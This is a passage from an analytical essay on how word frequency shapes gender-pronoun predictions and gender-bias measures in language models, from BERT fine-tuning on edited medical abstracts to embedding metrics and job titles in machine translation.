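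With the counts for physicians and nurses, if each step removed 1% of the error for physicians, it would remove only 0.21% of the error for nurses. After 300 steps, 5% of the original error would be left for physicians and 52% for nurses. Adam scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients (the corrections computed from the errors), which largely cancels this disadvantage for rarer words. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency.

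This result applies only indirectly to "nurse". In that experiment, the model had to predict the rare words, whereas MOBERT had to predict "they" or "their", which are common, with "nurse" as part of the context. Still, if Schaefer and Roberts used Adam, as is standard for BERT, the advantage of "physician" was probably smaller than the ratio of the counts (4.7 to 1) suggests.

Rare words still take longer to learn. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) compares when a model learns each token (a word or piece of a word) with how often the token occurs in the training text. The model learns the most frequent tokens early and the rare ones much later, with only small irregularities in between.

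### Why the count matters at all

If training went on long enough, the number of examples would stop affecting the prediction. Suppose a model sees the same sentence about a nurse many times, with "her" in 90% of cases and "their" in 10%. When the model gives "their" a probability below 10%, training raises it on balance, and when the probability is above 10%, training lowers it. The probability settles at 10%, whether there were 100 examples or 100,000.

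So the share of each pronoun determines the value the prediction moves toward, and the count determines how close it gets before training stops. MOBERT made only three passes through the abstracts. If the reported figure is an edit count, at most 64 of the 379,000 abstracts, or about one in 5,900, had an edited pronoun for a nurse. Between those abstracts, the model trained on thousands of others, which kept changing the shared layers.

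The editing changed the share of neutral pronouns as well as their count. Among the pronouns that Llama labelled as referring to an occupation, the neutral share rose to nearly 100% for both physicians and nurses. If those had been the only relevant examples, training would have moved the predictions for both occupations toward that same share, with the physician predictions closer to it. But if the abstracts kept many gendered pronouns for nurses who were study participants or named individuals, training was moving the nurse predictions toward a lower neutral share.

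### A toy model

A simple formula shows how much of the gap the edit counts could explain. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to MOBERT's internal workings:

neutral probability = (n + a × 0.04) / (n + a)

Here n is the edit count and a is the weight of the prior association, measured in examples. The starting rate, 0.04, comes from 1965BERT. With a = 50, the model behaves as if it had already seen 50 examples of the occupation, two of them neutral. Statisticians use the same kind of formula to combine an earlier belief with new data.

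| Occupation | Edit count (n) | Neutral probability, a = 50 | Neutral probability, a = 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 298 | 86% | 65% |
| Surgeon | 135 | 74% | 46% |
| Doctor | 89 | 65% | 37% |
| Practitioner | 68 | 59% | 31% |
| Nurse | 64 | 58% | 30% |

A weight of 50 gives a reasonable result for practitioners, whose measured rate was 60%, but it gives 58% for nurses, whose measured rate was 30%. Matching the rate for nurses takes a weight of about 172, which would lower practitioners to 31% and surgeons to 46% if applied to every occupation. No single weight can match the rates for both practitioners and nurses, because their counts are nearly the same. If the measured rates are right, the association for "nurse" would need about 3.5 times the weight of the one for "practitioner".

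Chance could also explain the mismatch. If each nurse sentence had a 58% chance of a neutral pronoun, a set of ten sentences would contain three or fewer neutral pronouns about 7% of the time. So the toy model doesn't prove that nurses had a stronger prior association.

The extra weight could come from examples of "she" or "her" for nurses left in the edited abstracts, rather than from what BERT-Base had already learned about nurses. With a = 50, about 106 such examples would also bring the rate down to 30%. Schaefer and Roberts could check this by counting the gendered pronouns for nurses that remain in those abstracts. If there are almost none, BERT-Base's earlier training is the more likely source.

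The choice of 0.04 is debatable too. MOBERT started from BERT-Base, which predicted a neutral pronoun in 40% of the test sentences, and 4% is roughly the rate MOBERT would have reached without the edits. With 0.40 in the formula, no weight could bring the neutral-pronoun rate for nurses below 40%. A rate of 30% would then mean that either BERT-Base was already less likely to predict neutral pronouns for nurses than for the other occupations, or the gendered pronouns left in the abstracts lowered the rate.

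### Top choices are not probabilities

The toy model produces a probability, but the neutral pronoun rate counts only MOBERT's top choices. If the probabilities were the same in every nurse sentence, "they" would be the top choice in all of them or in none. A measured rate of 30% is therefore possible only if the probabilities vary between sentences.

The comparison is fairer if the toy model allows for variation between sentences. Suppose the log-odds of a neutral pronoun (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a gendered one) vary with a standard deviation of 1 around the toy model's value, and all the gendered probability goes to one pronoun. With a = 50, the expected rates are 97% for physicians, 85% for surgeons, 74% for doctors, 65% for practitioners and 62% for nurses. This is closer to MOBERT's results at the top of the table, where a moderately high probability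 becomes a very high rate. But practitioners and nurses are still only about two points apart. Matching their measured rates takes weights of about 57 for "practitioner" and 121 for "nurse", a ratio of roughly 2 rather than 3.5.

Gender share also affects whether "they" is the top choice. At 45%, "they" is the top choice if "he" has 30% and "she" 25%, but not if "she" has 50% and "he" 5%. An occupation with a lopsided gender share therefore needs a higher neutral probability to get the same score. This would lower the score for nurses if nearly all of their gendered probability went to "she", but it could lower the score for physicians just as much if nearly all of theirs went to "he".

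Recording the probabilities would have avoided much of this problem. Schaefer and Roberts could still record them for the same 50 sentences, which would show whether MOBERT gave "they" a slightly or much lower probability in the seven nurse sentences where it ranked a gendered pronoun higher.

### What happens when researchers control the counts

The best evidence that counts change a BERT model's predictions comes from a study of verbs. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia and tested whether the models chose the right verb form for a subject. In a sentence such as "The section ___ nothing", the model should give "adds" a higher score than "add". This test is very similar to comparing the scores for "her" and "their" in a gap, except that grammar determines the right answer.

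Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training data, then put some back. They trained nine models on data that included each form of these verbs between 1 and 10,000 times. The singular and plural forms were equally common, so only the absolute count varied. The error rate fell with each increase in the count. The models needed between 10 and 100 examples to learn whether a verb form was singular or plural.

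The 64 edits for nurses fall within that range, but the comparison is loose. A new verb form has no prior association to overcome, whereas MOBERT had to replace one pronoun with another for words that BERT-Base had already learned.

A second experiment is more relevant to that problem. Wei and colleagues held the count of the correct form at 100 or 1,000 and varied the count of the competing form. Errors increased as the competing form became more common. In the original data, without any controls, the models made errors in 62.5% of deliberately meaningless test sentences when the competing form was at least 16 times as common as the correct one, and in 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the competing one.

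The models seemed to encode the information they needed to choose the right verb form. Wei and colleagues trained a separate classifier to read a verb's number from BERT's internal representation, and its accuracy didn't depend on how common the competing form was. BERT still gave the more common form a higher probability. Similarly, MOBERT may have learned the neutral usage for nurses from 64 edits and still given "her" a higher probability, because "her" appeared with "nurse" so many more times in BERT-Base's training data.

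Counts matter less when a model can rely on a rule. In ordinary sentences, Wei and colleagues' BERT made errors on 3.3% of the subject–verb pairs it had seen together in training and on 8.8% of those it hadn't. A model that had only memorised pairs would have done no better than guessing on the unseen ones. Wei and colleagues also cite Yu and colleagues, who found that language models handle the grammar of common nouns no better than that of rare ones.

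In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) found the same contrast in much larger models. They rebuilt a standard grammar test with words of different frequencies. In this test, a model should give the acceptable sentence in each pair a higher probability. The common words occurred roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of English, and the rarest at most about once in six million. Sentences with rare words were much less probable, but the accuracy of seven base models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points.

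The losses were larger where the answer depended on something specific to a word, including a noun's gender. For example, a model has to learn that "widower" means a man to determine whether "himself" can refer to one. It also has to learn the association between "nurse" and "she" from examples of the word, because no rule of grammar links them. But these results don't measure how frequency affects occupational stereotypes, because "nurse", unlike "widower", isn't gendered by definition.

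### Numbers and facts

Studies of arithmetic show some of the largest differences between common and rare terms. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, multiplication problems with two worked examples. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the least common tenth. For addition, where the model was much more accurate overall, the difference was 17 points. Even the rarer numbers had appeared millions of times in the training text.

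This is a correlation, and some common numbers may also be easier to multiply. The difference nearly disappeared when the model converted decades to years, probably because it only had to add a zero. As with verbs, frequency seems to matter most when there is no simple rule.

For facts, how often two terms occur together matters most. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital, and tested whether a single simple transformation inside the model could get from any subject to its answer. If so, changing the representation of Miles Davis in the right way makes the model predict that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. How well such changes worked correlated at 0.82 with the number of times the two terms appeared together, at 0.66 with the subject's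 own frequency, and at 0.59 with the answer's.

One reason to expect the edit count to matter more than the corpus frequency of "nurse" is that an edit creates a new pairing between an occupation and a neutral pronoun. A thousand more mentions of nurses without any pronoun would not strengthen that pairing, though they might improve the model's general representation of the word.

Merullo and colleagues also found that the simple transformations worked reliably in one 7-billion-parameter model once the two terms had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 in a 1-billion-parameter model. But a model can often give the right answer without such a transformation, so 298 edits may still have been enough for physicians. Given some examples, the 7-billion-parameter model named a star's constellation 84% of the time, although the pairs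 had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues also left out associations such as the one between pilots and men, because "pilot" doesn't determine "man" the way "France" determines "Paris".

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited documents and repeated part of the training to test whether such co-occurrences cause a model's behaviour. Their results supported a causal role, but changing the co-occurrences didn't account for everything the model had learned. Counting the right pairs is a good start, but a model may also learn the same association less directly from other sentences.

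### Frequency effects change with size and training time

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) examined when frequency effects appear. They trained models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same text in the same order and saved 154 versions of each. They then repeated the arithmetic test and adapted factual questions from Kandpal and colleagues, who had linked a model's ability to answer a question to how often the relevant names appear in its training text.

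In the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, a correlation between frequency and accuracy emerged after 65,000 training steps, 45% of the way through training. The gap in multiplication accuracy between common and rare numbers then grew as training continued. The correlation was largely absent from the smaller models.

MOBERT could still show a frequency effect even though BERT-Base has far fewer than 2.8 billion parameters. The small models in the arithmetic study mostly failed at the tasks whether the terms were common or rare, and choosing between pronouns is much easier than multiplying two numbers. Wei and colleagues also found clear frequency effects in models of BERT's size. However, the arithmetic study suggests that no single frequency effect applies to every model and task.

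In some tasks, frequency matters most near the start of training. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters and repeatedly asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At first, the models tended to name whichever country had appeared more often in the training text, a tendency that peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. The models then favoured the country in a particular position in the question, and learned to compare the areas only if the training text included enough examples of the task.

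The experiment also showed that the uneven counts caused the early preference. When Chan and colleagues sampled the ordinary text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the preference was much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. With naturally uneven counts, the preference never quite disappeared. Even late in training, the models were more accurate when the right answer was the more common country. The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, though not every model went through every phase on every task.

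The frequency that mattered here was that of the possible answers. In a pronoun test, these are "he", "she" and "they", and a model that has learned little about an occupation might default to whichever is most common in similar sentences. A rare job title could then get that pronoun rather than the one that fits the stereotype. Rudinger and colleagues warned of the opposite tendency, overconfidence about rare occupations. Chan and colleagues didn't test occupations, so we can only guess which tendency is stronger in a model like BERT.

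### The same text can produce different pronoun rates

Identical word counts don't guarantee identical pronoun predictions. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) built the Ettin models in *Seq vs Seq* to compare encoders (gap-filling models like BERT) with decoders (left-to-right models like GPT-2). They trained an encoder and a decoder on the same text at each size, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, so every occupation word had the same frequency and gender share in both models' training data.

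Weller and colleagues tested the models on part of Winogender with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female cases. They used pronoun prediction because pronoun resolution was too hard for most of the small models. The encoders chose neutral pronouns much more often than the decoders did. Both kinds favored male pronouns overall, the decoders perhaps slightly more. Larger models tended to use female pronouns more, and the male share fell steadily with size among the decoders but less regularly among the encoders.

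Weller and colleagues attribute the greater use of neutral pronouns to the encoders' training task. Encoders and decoders do learn differently from the same sentence. A decoder predicts every word, whereas the encoders had to predict 30% of them for most of the training and 15% at the end. In "The nurse finished her shift", a decoder predicts "her" from "The nurse finished", while an encoder can also use "shift".

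The scoring method could be partly responsible, however. Weller and colleagues had the encoders fill a gap, but for the decoders they compared whole sentences and took the most probable one. A whole-sentence score includes every word after the pronoun, so a decoder could give "they" a fairly high probability and still rank the sentence below the alternatives if the next few words were improbable after a singular "they". Scoring the encoders on whole sentences too would help separate the effect of training from the effect of the scoring method.

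## When the bias measure itself depends on word frequency

Frequency can also distort the measurement of bias. Even if a text treats two occupations the same way, the rarer one may look more or less gendered because of how a researcher turned the text into a score. Much of the research on frequency and gender uses such scores rather than pronoun tests. Its results apply to physicians and nurses only if those results aren't artifacts of the measure.

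### Log odds of co-occurrence

The simplest score is the log odds of "she", which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of "she" to "he" counts near an occupation word. It is zero when the counts are equal and positive when "she" is more common.

Suppose one occupation appears with "she" 15 times and with "he" 5 times, while another appears with "she" 1,500 times and with "he" 500 times. Both have a female gender share of 75% and log odds of 1.10, but the first score rests on only 20 mentions. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, give an approximate formula for the standard error of scores like this, where a and b are the two counts:

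standard error ≈ √(1/a + 1/b)

This gives 0.52 for the rare occupation and 0.05 for the common one. The 95% confidence interval is 1.1 to 8.3 uses of "she" for each "he" for the rare occupation, and 2.7 to 3.3 for the common one. As with the MOBERT test sentences, even the rare occupation's interval is too narrow if several of the mentions come from one article.

If a researcher ranks a few hundred occupations by log odds, the rare ones tend to cluster at both ends of the list, even if they are no more gendered on average than the common ones. Zero counts make this worse. The log odds are infinite for a word that appears three times with "he" and never with "she", so researchers usually add a small constant to each count. With a constant of 0.01, that word's score is −5.7, as if "he" were 301 times as common as "she".

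The advantage of counting is that we can see how uncertain the scores are. Valentini and colleagues compared scores for occupations in Wikipedia with the percentage of women in each job in the US. The correlation was 0.69, and it rose to 0.79 when they gave less weight to the noisier scores. Their score differs slightly from the plain log odds because it corrects for how common female and male words are overall. By this measure, "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one.

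### Gender scores from word embeddings

Models such as BERT represent words as vectors, called word embeddings. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Older methods, such as skip-gram and GloVe, use the same vector for a word in every sentence.

Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The usual gender score for a word w is a difference between two averages:

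gender score(w) = average cosine similarity to "she" words − average cosine similarity to "he" words

*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with "secretary", whose vector lies closer to "she", and "engineer", which lies closer to "he". The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) extends this score by comparing two groups of words, such as science and arts terms.

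An embedding can pick up indirect associations that co-occurrence counts miss. If "midwife" rarely appeared near "she" but often appeared near "maternity" and "ward", and those words did appear near "she", the vector for "midwife" might still be close to the vector for "she". But a cosine similarity has no obvious standard error, and it may reflect something other than meaning.

### Scores from a shuffled Wikipedia

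Word frequency often affects measures of gender bias. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) trained skip-gram and GloVe embeddings on the April 2021 English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion words after cleaning. They computed gender scores for the 222,144 words that occurred at least 100 times, using eight female words (such as "she" and "daughter") and eight male ones. The most common words had male scores on average with both methods, and the rarer words had female scores with GloVe.

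To test whether common words really have more male associations, Valentini and colleagues made five copies of Wikipedia with all the words in random order. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so no word had any real association with either gender. Average scores still became more male as frequency rose, and the effect was large for words with about 10,000 or more occurrences. Rare words still had female scores with GloVe and slightly male ones with skip-gram. The score based on counting stayed roughly flat across frequencies, with a slight male skew.

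This is strong evidence that the measure itself produces the pattern, since nothing else in the shuffled text could. This probably happens because embeddings encode frequency as well as meaning, and "he" is much more common than "she" (11.8 million occurrences versus 3.5 million). Common words therefore end up closer to "he" regardless of their meaning.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, studied how the dependence on frequency develops during training. After one pass through a shuffled Wikipedia, the vectors of rare words had probably moved little from where they started. Frequency became more prominent with each pass, and by the end it explained more of the variation between skip-gram vectors than anything else. The dependence appeared in all 78 combinations of training settings they tested, so a researcher can't avoid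 it just by choosing better settings.

They also randomly deleted sentences containing "he" from the original Wikipedia, reducing the count of "he" in steps from about 12 million to 10,000, while the count of "she" hardly changed. With GloVe, "war" and "battle" eventually scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler".

Valentini and colleagues treat all of these shifts as errors, but I think some are easier to defend than others. After the deletions, "war" did appear near "she" more often than near "he", so a language model trained on that text should predict "she" more often near "war". A female score for "war" is wrong only if the researcher wants to know how the text portrays men and women, regardless of how often it mentions them. The result for "lioness" is much harder to defend, because its score moved towards "he" as "he" became rarer.

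### Frequency as an obstacle to removing gender

If frequency changes where "he" and "she" words lie, it can also interfere with attempts to remove gender from embeddings. The Hard Debias method estimates a gender direction from the differences between ten pairs of vectors, such as "he" minus "she", and subtracts that direction from words that should be neutral, such as "doctor". Wang, Lin and colleagues suspected in *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) that frequency was distorting this direction.

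To test the effect of word frequency, researchers trained GloVe on a billion-word corpus, then retrained it after duplicating sentences that contained "boy". The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", and its angle to the other pairs' difference vectors also changed. Changing the frequency of "daughter" had a similar effect. These results show that frequency affects the difference vectors, though a 5.8% change is modest.

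Wang and colleagues' remedy is to remove one more direction from the embeddings before applying Hard Debias. Earlier research had found that the directions in which embeddings vary most tend to encode word frequency. Wang and colleagues tried removing each of these in turn and chose the one whose removal worked best, which was the second for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec.

| GloVe embeddings | WinoBias Type 1 gap | WinoBias Type 2 gap | Accuracy of sorting 1,000 words by gender |
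|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.0 points | 15.2 points | 100% |
| Hard Debias | 19.7 points | 2.3 points | 62.1% |
| Double-Hard Debias | 7.7 points | 0.9 points | 55.5% |

The last column shows how well a clustering program could separate the 500 most male words from the 500 most female ones (50% is chance). This is the weakest evidence in the table, because Wang and colleagues used the same kind of test to choose which direction to remove. The WinoBias results are more convincing because they come from a pronoun resolution system that used the embeddings. But part of the improvement in WinoBias results came from lower accuracy on stereotypical sentences, and the average score on Type 1 sentences hardly changed (62.9 to 62.2).

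These results show that removing the extra direction helps, but they don't show that it helps because the direction encodes frequency. Wang and colleagues picked the direction whose removal most reduced gender clustering, and that direction might contain gender information that Hard Debias had missed. Removing the direction most correlated with word counts, regardless of its effect on gender clustering, would have tested their explanation better.

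### Rare names in BERT and similar models

BERT's vector for a word changes with the sentence, so results from GloVe may not apply to BERT. *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) studied 3,757 American first names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, estimating each name's frequency from copies or reconstructions of the models' training text. Names are a useful comparison for occupations because they also carry gender associations and vary widely in frequency.

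In BERT, the more common a female name was, the more strongly it was associated with family rather than career (a rank correlation of −0.55 between frequency and the career association). This is the opposite of what we would expect if rare words were more biased, and it fits a simple account in which each example strengthens an association. The correlation was weaker in XLNet (−0.33) and close to zero in GPT-2 and T5 (both about 0.06). For science versus arts, the correlation was negative in BERT and positive in GPT-2, so these results show no general rule about frequency and gender bias.

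Wolfe and Caliskan also put every name into the same 1,000 sentences from Reddit and measured how much its vector varied from sentence to sentence. The vectors of rare names varied less in all four models, with rank correlations between a name's frequency and the similarity of its vectors ranging from −0.52 to −0.76. They concluded that the models had overfitted rare names, meaning the models relied too heavily on the few contexts in which those names appeared in the training data.

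Part of the case for overfitting no longer holds. It depended on a second measurement, of how much each layer changes a name's initial vector. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in the code for that measurement and found no significant correlation with frequency after fixing it. The erratum doesn't affect the other results.

The remaining results still depend on cosine similarity. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that in BERT it understates the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements, even for two uses of the same word. Rare names might seem to vary less between sentences partly because cosine similarity exaggerates the variation of common ones. In skip-gram and GloVe, by contrast, frequent words look too similar, so a correction that works for one kind of embedding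 could make another worse.

### Do these problems persist in current models?

Some of the geometry underlying bias measures depends on word frequency. In many models, the vectors point in a narrow range of directions, which makes unrelated words look similar. This property is called anisotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measured it in six recent large models and found about 60 times as much in GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as in the next most affected model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) found that the vectors of rare tokens keep moving more during training than those of frequent tokens.

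Anisotropy can change the conclusion of a bias test. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, corrected for it in seven older models, including BERT and GPT-2, and repeated ten standard tests on each. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. In BERT, the association between science and men rose from an effect size of 0.48 to 1.15 and became significant. Anisotropy isn't the same as a frequency effect, though, and Ono and colleagues didn't test how much of the distortion came from frequency.

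In a much larger analysis, *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) computed gender scores for tens of thousands of words in 12 models, from older embeddings to frontier systems, and found that abstract words tend to have more male scores. For single words, the average correlation between male scores and concreteness was −0.085, and −0.091 after controlling for word frequency, so frequency doesn't explain this finding. Frequency could still distort the scores of individual occupations, because the control removes its effect from this one comparison without correcting the scores themselves.

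Nobody appears to have repeated the shuffling experiment with a current language model. Using a frontier model would be prohibitively expensive, but a model of BERT's size would be enough to show whether the effect extends beyond GloVe and skip-gram. Researchers still use these scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to job postings with embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families. It sensibly treats the results as indirect evidence, because the embedding models were not the chat models whose behaviour it had tested.

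### What can affect a direct pronoun test

Distortions of cosine similarity can't create the difference between physicians and nurses in the MOBERT test, because Schaefer and Roberts compared the model's predictions for a blank and never computed a gender score. BERT makes those predictions using vectors that may well encode word frequency. But if that changes which pronoun the model rates as more likely, the change is part of the behaviour that anyone using the model will encounter.

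The frequency of the pronouns can affect the test. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that constants in the final layer push predictions towards words that are common in general, though less so in larger models. These constants add the same amount to the score of "his" whatever the occupation. In the Wikipedia counts, "his" is about 2.6 times as common as "her", so this push should make "their" harder to predict where the main alternative is "his". If the main alternative was "his" for physicians and "her" for nurses, pronoun frequency would have narrowed the gap between them rather than caused it.

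The same difference in frequency affects how to read the 3.7 figure for "nurse". In the 2021 Wikipedia counts, the male words were about three times as common as the female ones. If the ratio was similar in the 2014 edition that produced the figure, "nurse" appeared near only about 1.3 female words for each male one, a female share of roughly 56%. The corrected score is better for studying stereotypes in a text, but a model learns to predict pronouns from the uncorrected share.

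Sampling error in the training text can affect a pronoun test, because a model learns from whatever mix of pronouns happens to appear with a rare job title. This is probably not a problem for "nurse" in BERT-Base's large training corpus, and it doesn't affect the direction of the edits in the medical abstracts, which were all towards neutral pronouns.

An embedding score could still mislead someone trying to explain the test result. If a researcher used one to check whether BERT-Base had a stronger prior association for "nurse" than for "physician", some of the difference might come from the frequencies of the two words. The researcher could avoid this problem by using BERT-Base's pronoun probabilities in the test sentences, and could compute them again with the occupation word hidden to see how much of the preference came from the rest of the sentence.

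## Profession names in translation: rare feminine forms

The English word "doctor" is the same for a man and a woman, so counting it doesn't show how often a text mentions doctors of either gender. German has a separate word for each, "Arzt" and "Ärztin", and researchers can count both. Iluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, used such counts to study why translation systems get women's job titles wrong more often than men's. (The preprint spells the first author's name "Eluz".)

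### Why the translator has to choose

English mostly shows a person's gender through pronouns, while German, Spanish and Hebrew also show it in the job title. To translate "The doctor finished her shift" into German, a system has to infer from "her" that the doctor is an "Ärztin". Translating "doctor" as "Arzt" would be wrong. In the MOBERT test, by contrast, neither "his" nor "their" was an error.

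The test sentences came from WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences that Stanovsky and colleagues assembled in 2019 from Winogender and WinoBias. Xu and Mendes (2026), in *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*, give a typical example: "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." Grammatically, "she" could be either person, but the context suggests the developer. The translator therefore has to resolve the pronoun and produce the matching form of "developer". If it produces a masculine form, the score doesn't show whether it linked "she" to the designer or resolved the pronoun correctly and still wrote the more common word.

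### Counting the forms

Iluz and colleagues tested two systems on translation from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew. OpusMT is a family of models trained on OPUS, a public collection of translations, and mBART50 is a single model that covers 50 languages. Three native speakers of each target language translated 40 professions from WinoBias. Half of these professions are mostly male in US labour statistics, and half are mostly female. The researchers generally kept a pair of masculine and feminine forms if at least two speakers had proposed it, which left 67 pairs in German, 54 in Hebrew and 45 in Spanish.

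Iluz and colleagues then counted these forms in OPUS-100, a sample of OPUS with about a million sentences per language, including film subtitles, software documentation and the Bible. In German, they found 1,351 occurrences of feminine forms, and the ratio they report implies about 12,900 of masculine ones, so about 9.5% were feminine. Each feminine form appeared only about 20 times on average, so the counts for individual professions are rough estimates of how often they appeared in OpusMT's training data. Other translation data is also unbalanced. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (2024) puts the ratio of male to female references in Spanish at 4 to 1 in Europarl and between 5 and 6 to 1 in WMT-News, two widely used datasets.

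The masculine count, however, also includes people whose gender is unknown, because German traditionally uses the masculine form for them. As a result, "doctor" is translated as "Arzt" in many training sentences that don't specify a gender. Those translations are correct by German convention, but they also train the model to use the masculine form by default.

The researchers calculated an F1 score for each form. Suppose half the doctors in a test are women and a system always writes "Arzt". It uses the right form for every male doctor but is right only half the times it uses the word, so "Arzt" gets an F1 score of 67 and "Ärztin" gets 0.

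### Common forms are more accurate

In all three languages, forms that were more common in OPUS-100 had higher F1 scores, and the correlations were statistically significant. We would expect this if rarity made feminine forms harder to produce.

But these correlations seem to pool masculine and feminine forms. Masculine forms were more common and more accurate, so pooling alone could produce a correlation, even if count had no effect on accuracy among the feminine forms. A stronger test would compare common feminine forms with rare ones.

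The count of a gendered form also depends on both how often the corpus mentions the profession and how often those mentions use that form. Suppose a corpus mentions engineers 1,000 times, 5% of them with the feminine form, and librarians 100 times, 50% of them with the feminine form. Each feminine form occurs 50 times, but the masculine form occurs 950 times for engineers and only 50 times for librarians. Wei and colleagues separated these two effects for verbs by holding one form's count constant and varying the count of the competing form, but the correlations for professions don't separate them.

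Accuracy can also overstate how much a translator uses the pronoun. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in "he" and "she", and counts a pair as correct only if both translations have the right gender. Translating into Italian, OPUS-MT had an ordinary accuracy of 42.6% but got only 6.1% of pairs right. For mBART, the figures were 60.9% and 38.5%.

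Of the pairs that OPUS-MT got right, 82% involved stereotypically female professions. This fits a frequency explanation, because both forms of those job titles are probably fairly common in the training text. But Manna and colleagues didn't count the forms, so the result doesn't show whether the female share or the number of examples was responsible.

### Could word splitting be the cause?

Like BERT, translation models split words that aren't in their vocabulary into pieces, and common words are more likely to get their own token. A vocabulary might contain "Arzt" but not "Ärztin", which would become "Ärzt" and "in". To write the feminine form, the model would have to predict two tokens in a row. If it gave each a probability of 0.8, the whole word would have a probability of 0.64.

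The errors might occur because feminine forms are split into several tokens, rather than because the model has seen too few examples of them. Iluz and colleagues found that feminine forms tended to have more tokens than masculine ones. With mBART50, almost no feminine forms were a single token in any of the three languages. The difference was smaller in Spanish, where the feminine form often replaces an ending instead of adding one, as in "consejero" and "consejera" (adviser). Forms that went against a stereotype also had more tokens than those that matched it.

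At first, splitting seemed to explain some of the bias. For each pair of forms, the researchers compared the difference in token count with the difference in F1 score. The more extra tokens the anti-stereotypical form had, the more strongly OpusMT tended to favour the stereotypical one. The correlations were −0.37 in German and Spanish and −0.41 in Hebrew, all statistically significant. The correlations for masculine versus feminine forms were weaker, from −0.11 to −0.25, and none was significant.

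But rare words are more likely to be split, so frequency could produce this pattern even if splitting had no effect. The researchers therefore tested whether the number of tokens was still related to accuracy after accounting for frequency. They used the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks whether values tend to rise or fall across ordered groups, and found no detectable effect of splitting in German (p = 0.78), Spanish (p = 0.62) or Hebrew (p = 0.39).

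Iluz and colleagues go too far when they conclude from this test that splitting isn't a significant contributor. A high p-value means the data are compatible with no effect, but may also be compatible with a modest one. The p-values for the earlier correlations imply that each used only about 37 to 47 pairs, or roughly 80 individual forms. With 80 forms, an ordinary correlation test would miss a true correlation of 0.2 more than half the time. Controlling for frequency makes an effect even harder to detect, because there are few common words with many tokens or rare words with only one. An estimate of the remaining effect's possible size would have been more useful than the p-values.

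There is good evidence that splitting affects a model's probabilities. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that some common methods build a vocabulary by adding pieces of text one at a time until it reaches a chosen size, such as 32,000. The last pieces added are very similar to the first ones left out, so a sudden drop in probability at the cutoff is probably due to splitting rather than frequency.

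In a model with 57 million parameters, a piece of text with its own token was about 17 times as probable as it would have been if split in two, compared with about 2.7 times in a model with 850 million. These experiments used only English text and didn't involve gender, so the figures may not apply to "Ärztin".

The two results are compatible, because a change in probability doesn't always change the translation. If a model would otherwise give "Ärztin" 100 times the probability of "Arzt", it will still write "Ärztin" after a 2.7-fold penalty. If the original ratio was 2 to 1, the same penalty would make it write "Arzt". Splitting should therefore matter most when the two forms would otherwise have similar probabilities, perhaps because the training data contained few examples of the feminine form or the pronoun had little effect on the prediction.

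Iluz and colleagues also cite Libovický and colleagues, who found similar gender bias in translation systems that work with individual characters. Those systems split every word, including the masculine forms, so their bias can't come from splitting only the feminine ones. Feminine forms still tend to have more characters, so this doesn't rule out an effect of length. Splitting may add to the bias, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

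This explanation is even less likely to account for the difference between physicians and nurses. "He", "she" and "they" are each a single token in BERT, so MOBERT didn't need extra steps to produce any of them.

### Training on equal numbers of men and women

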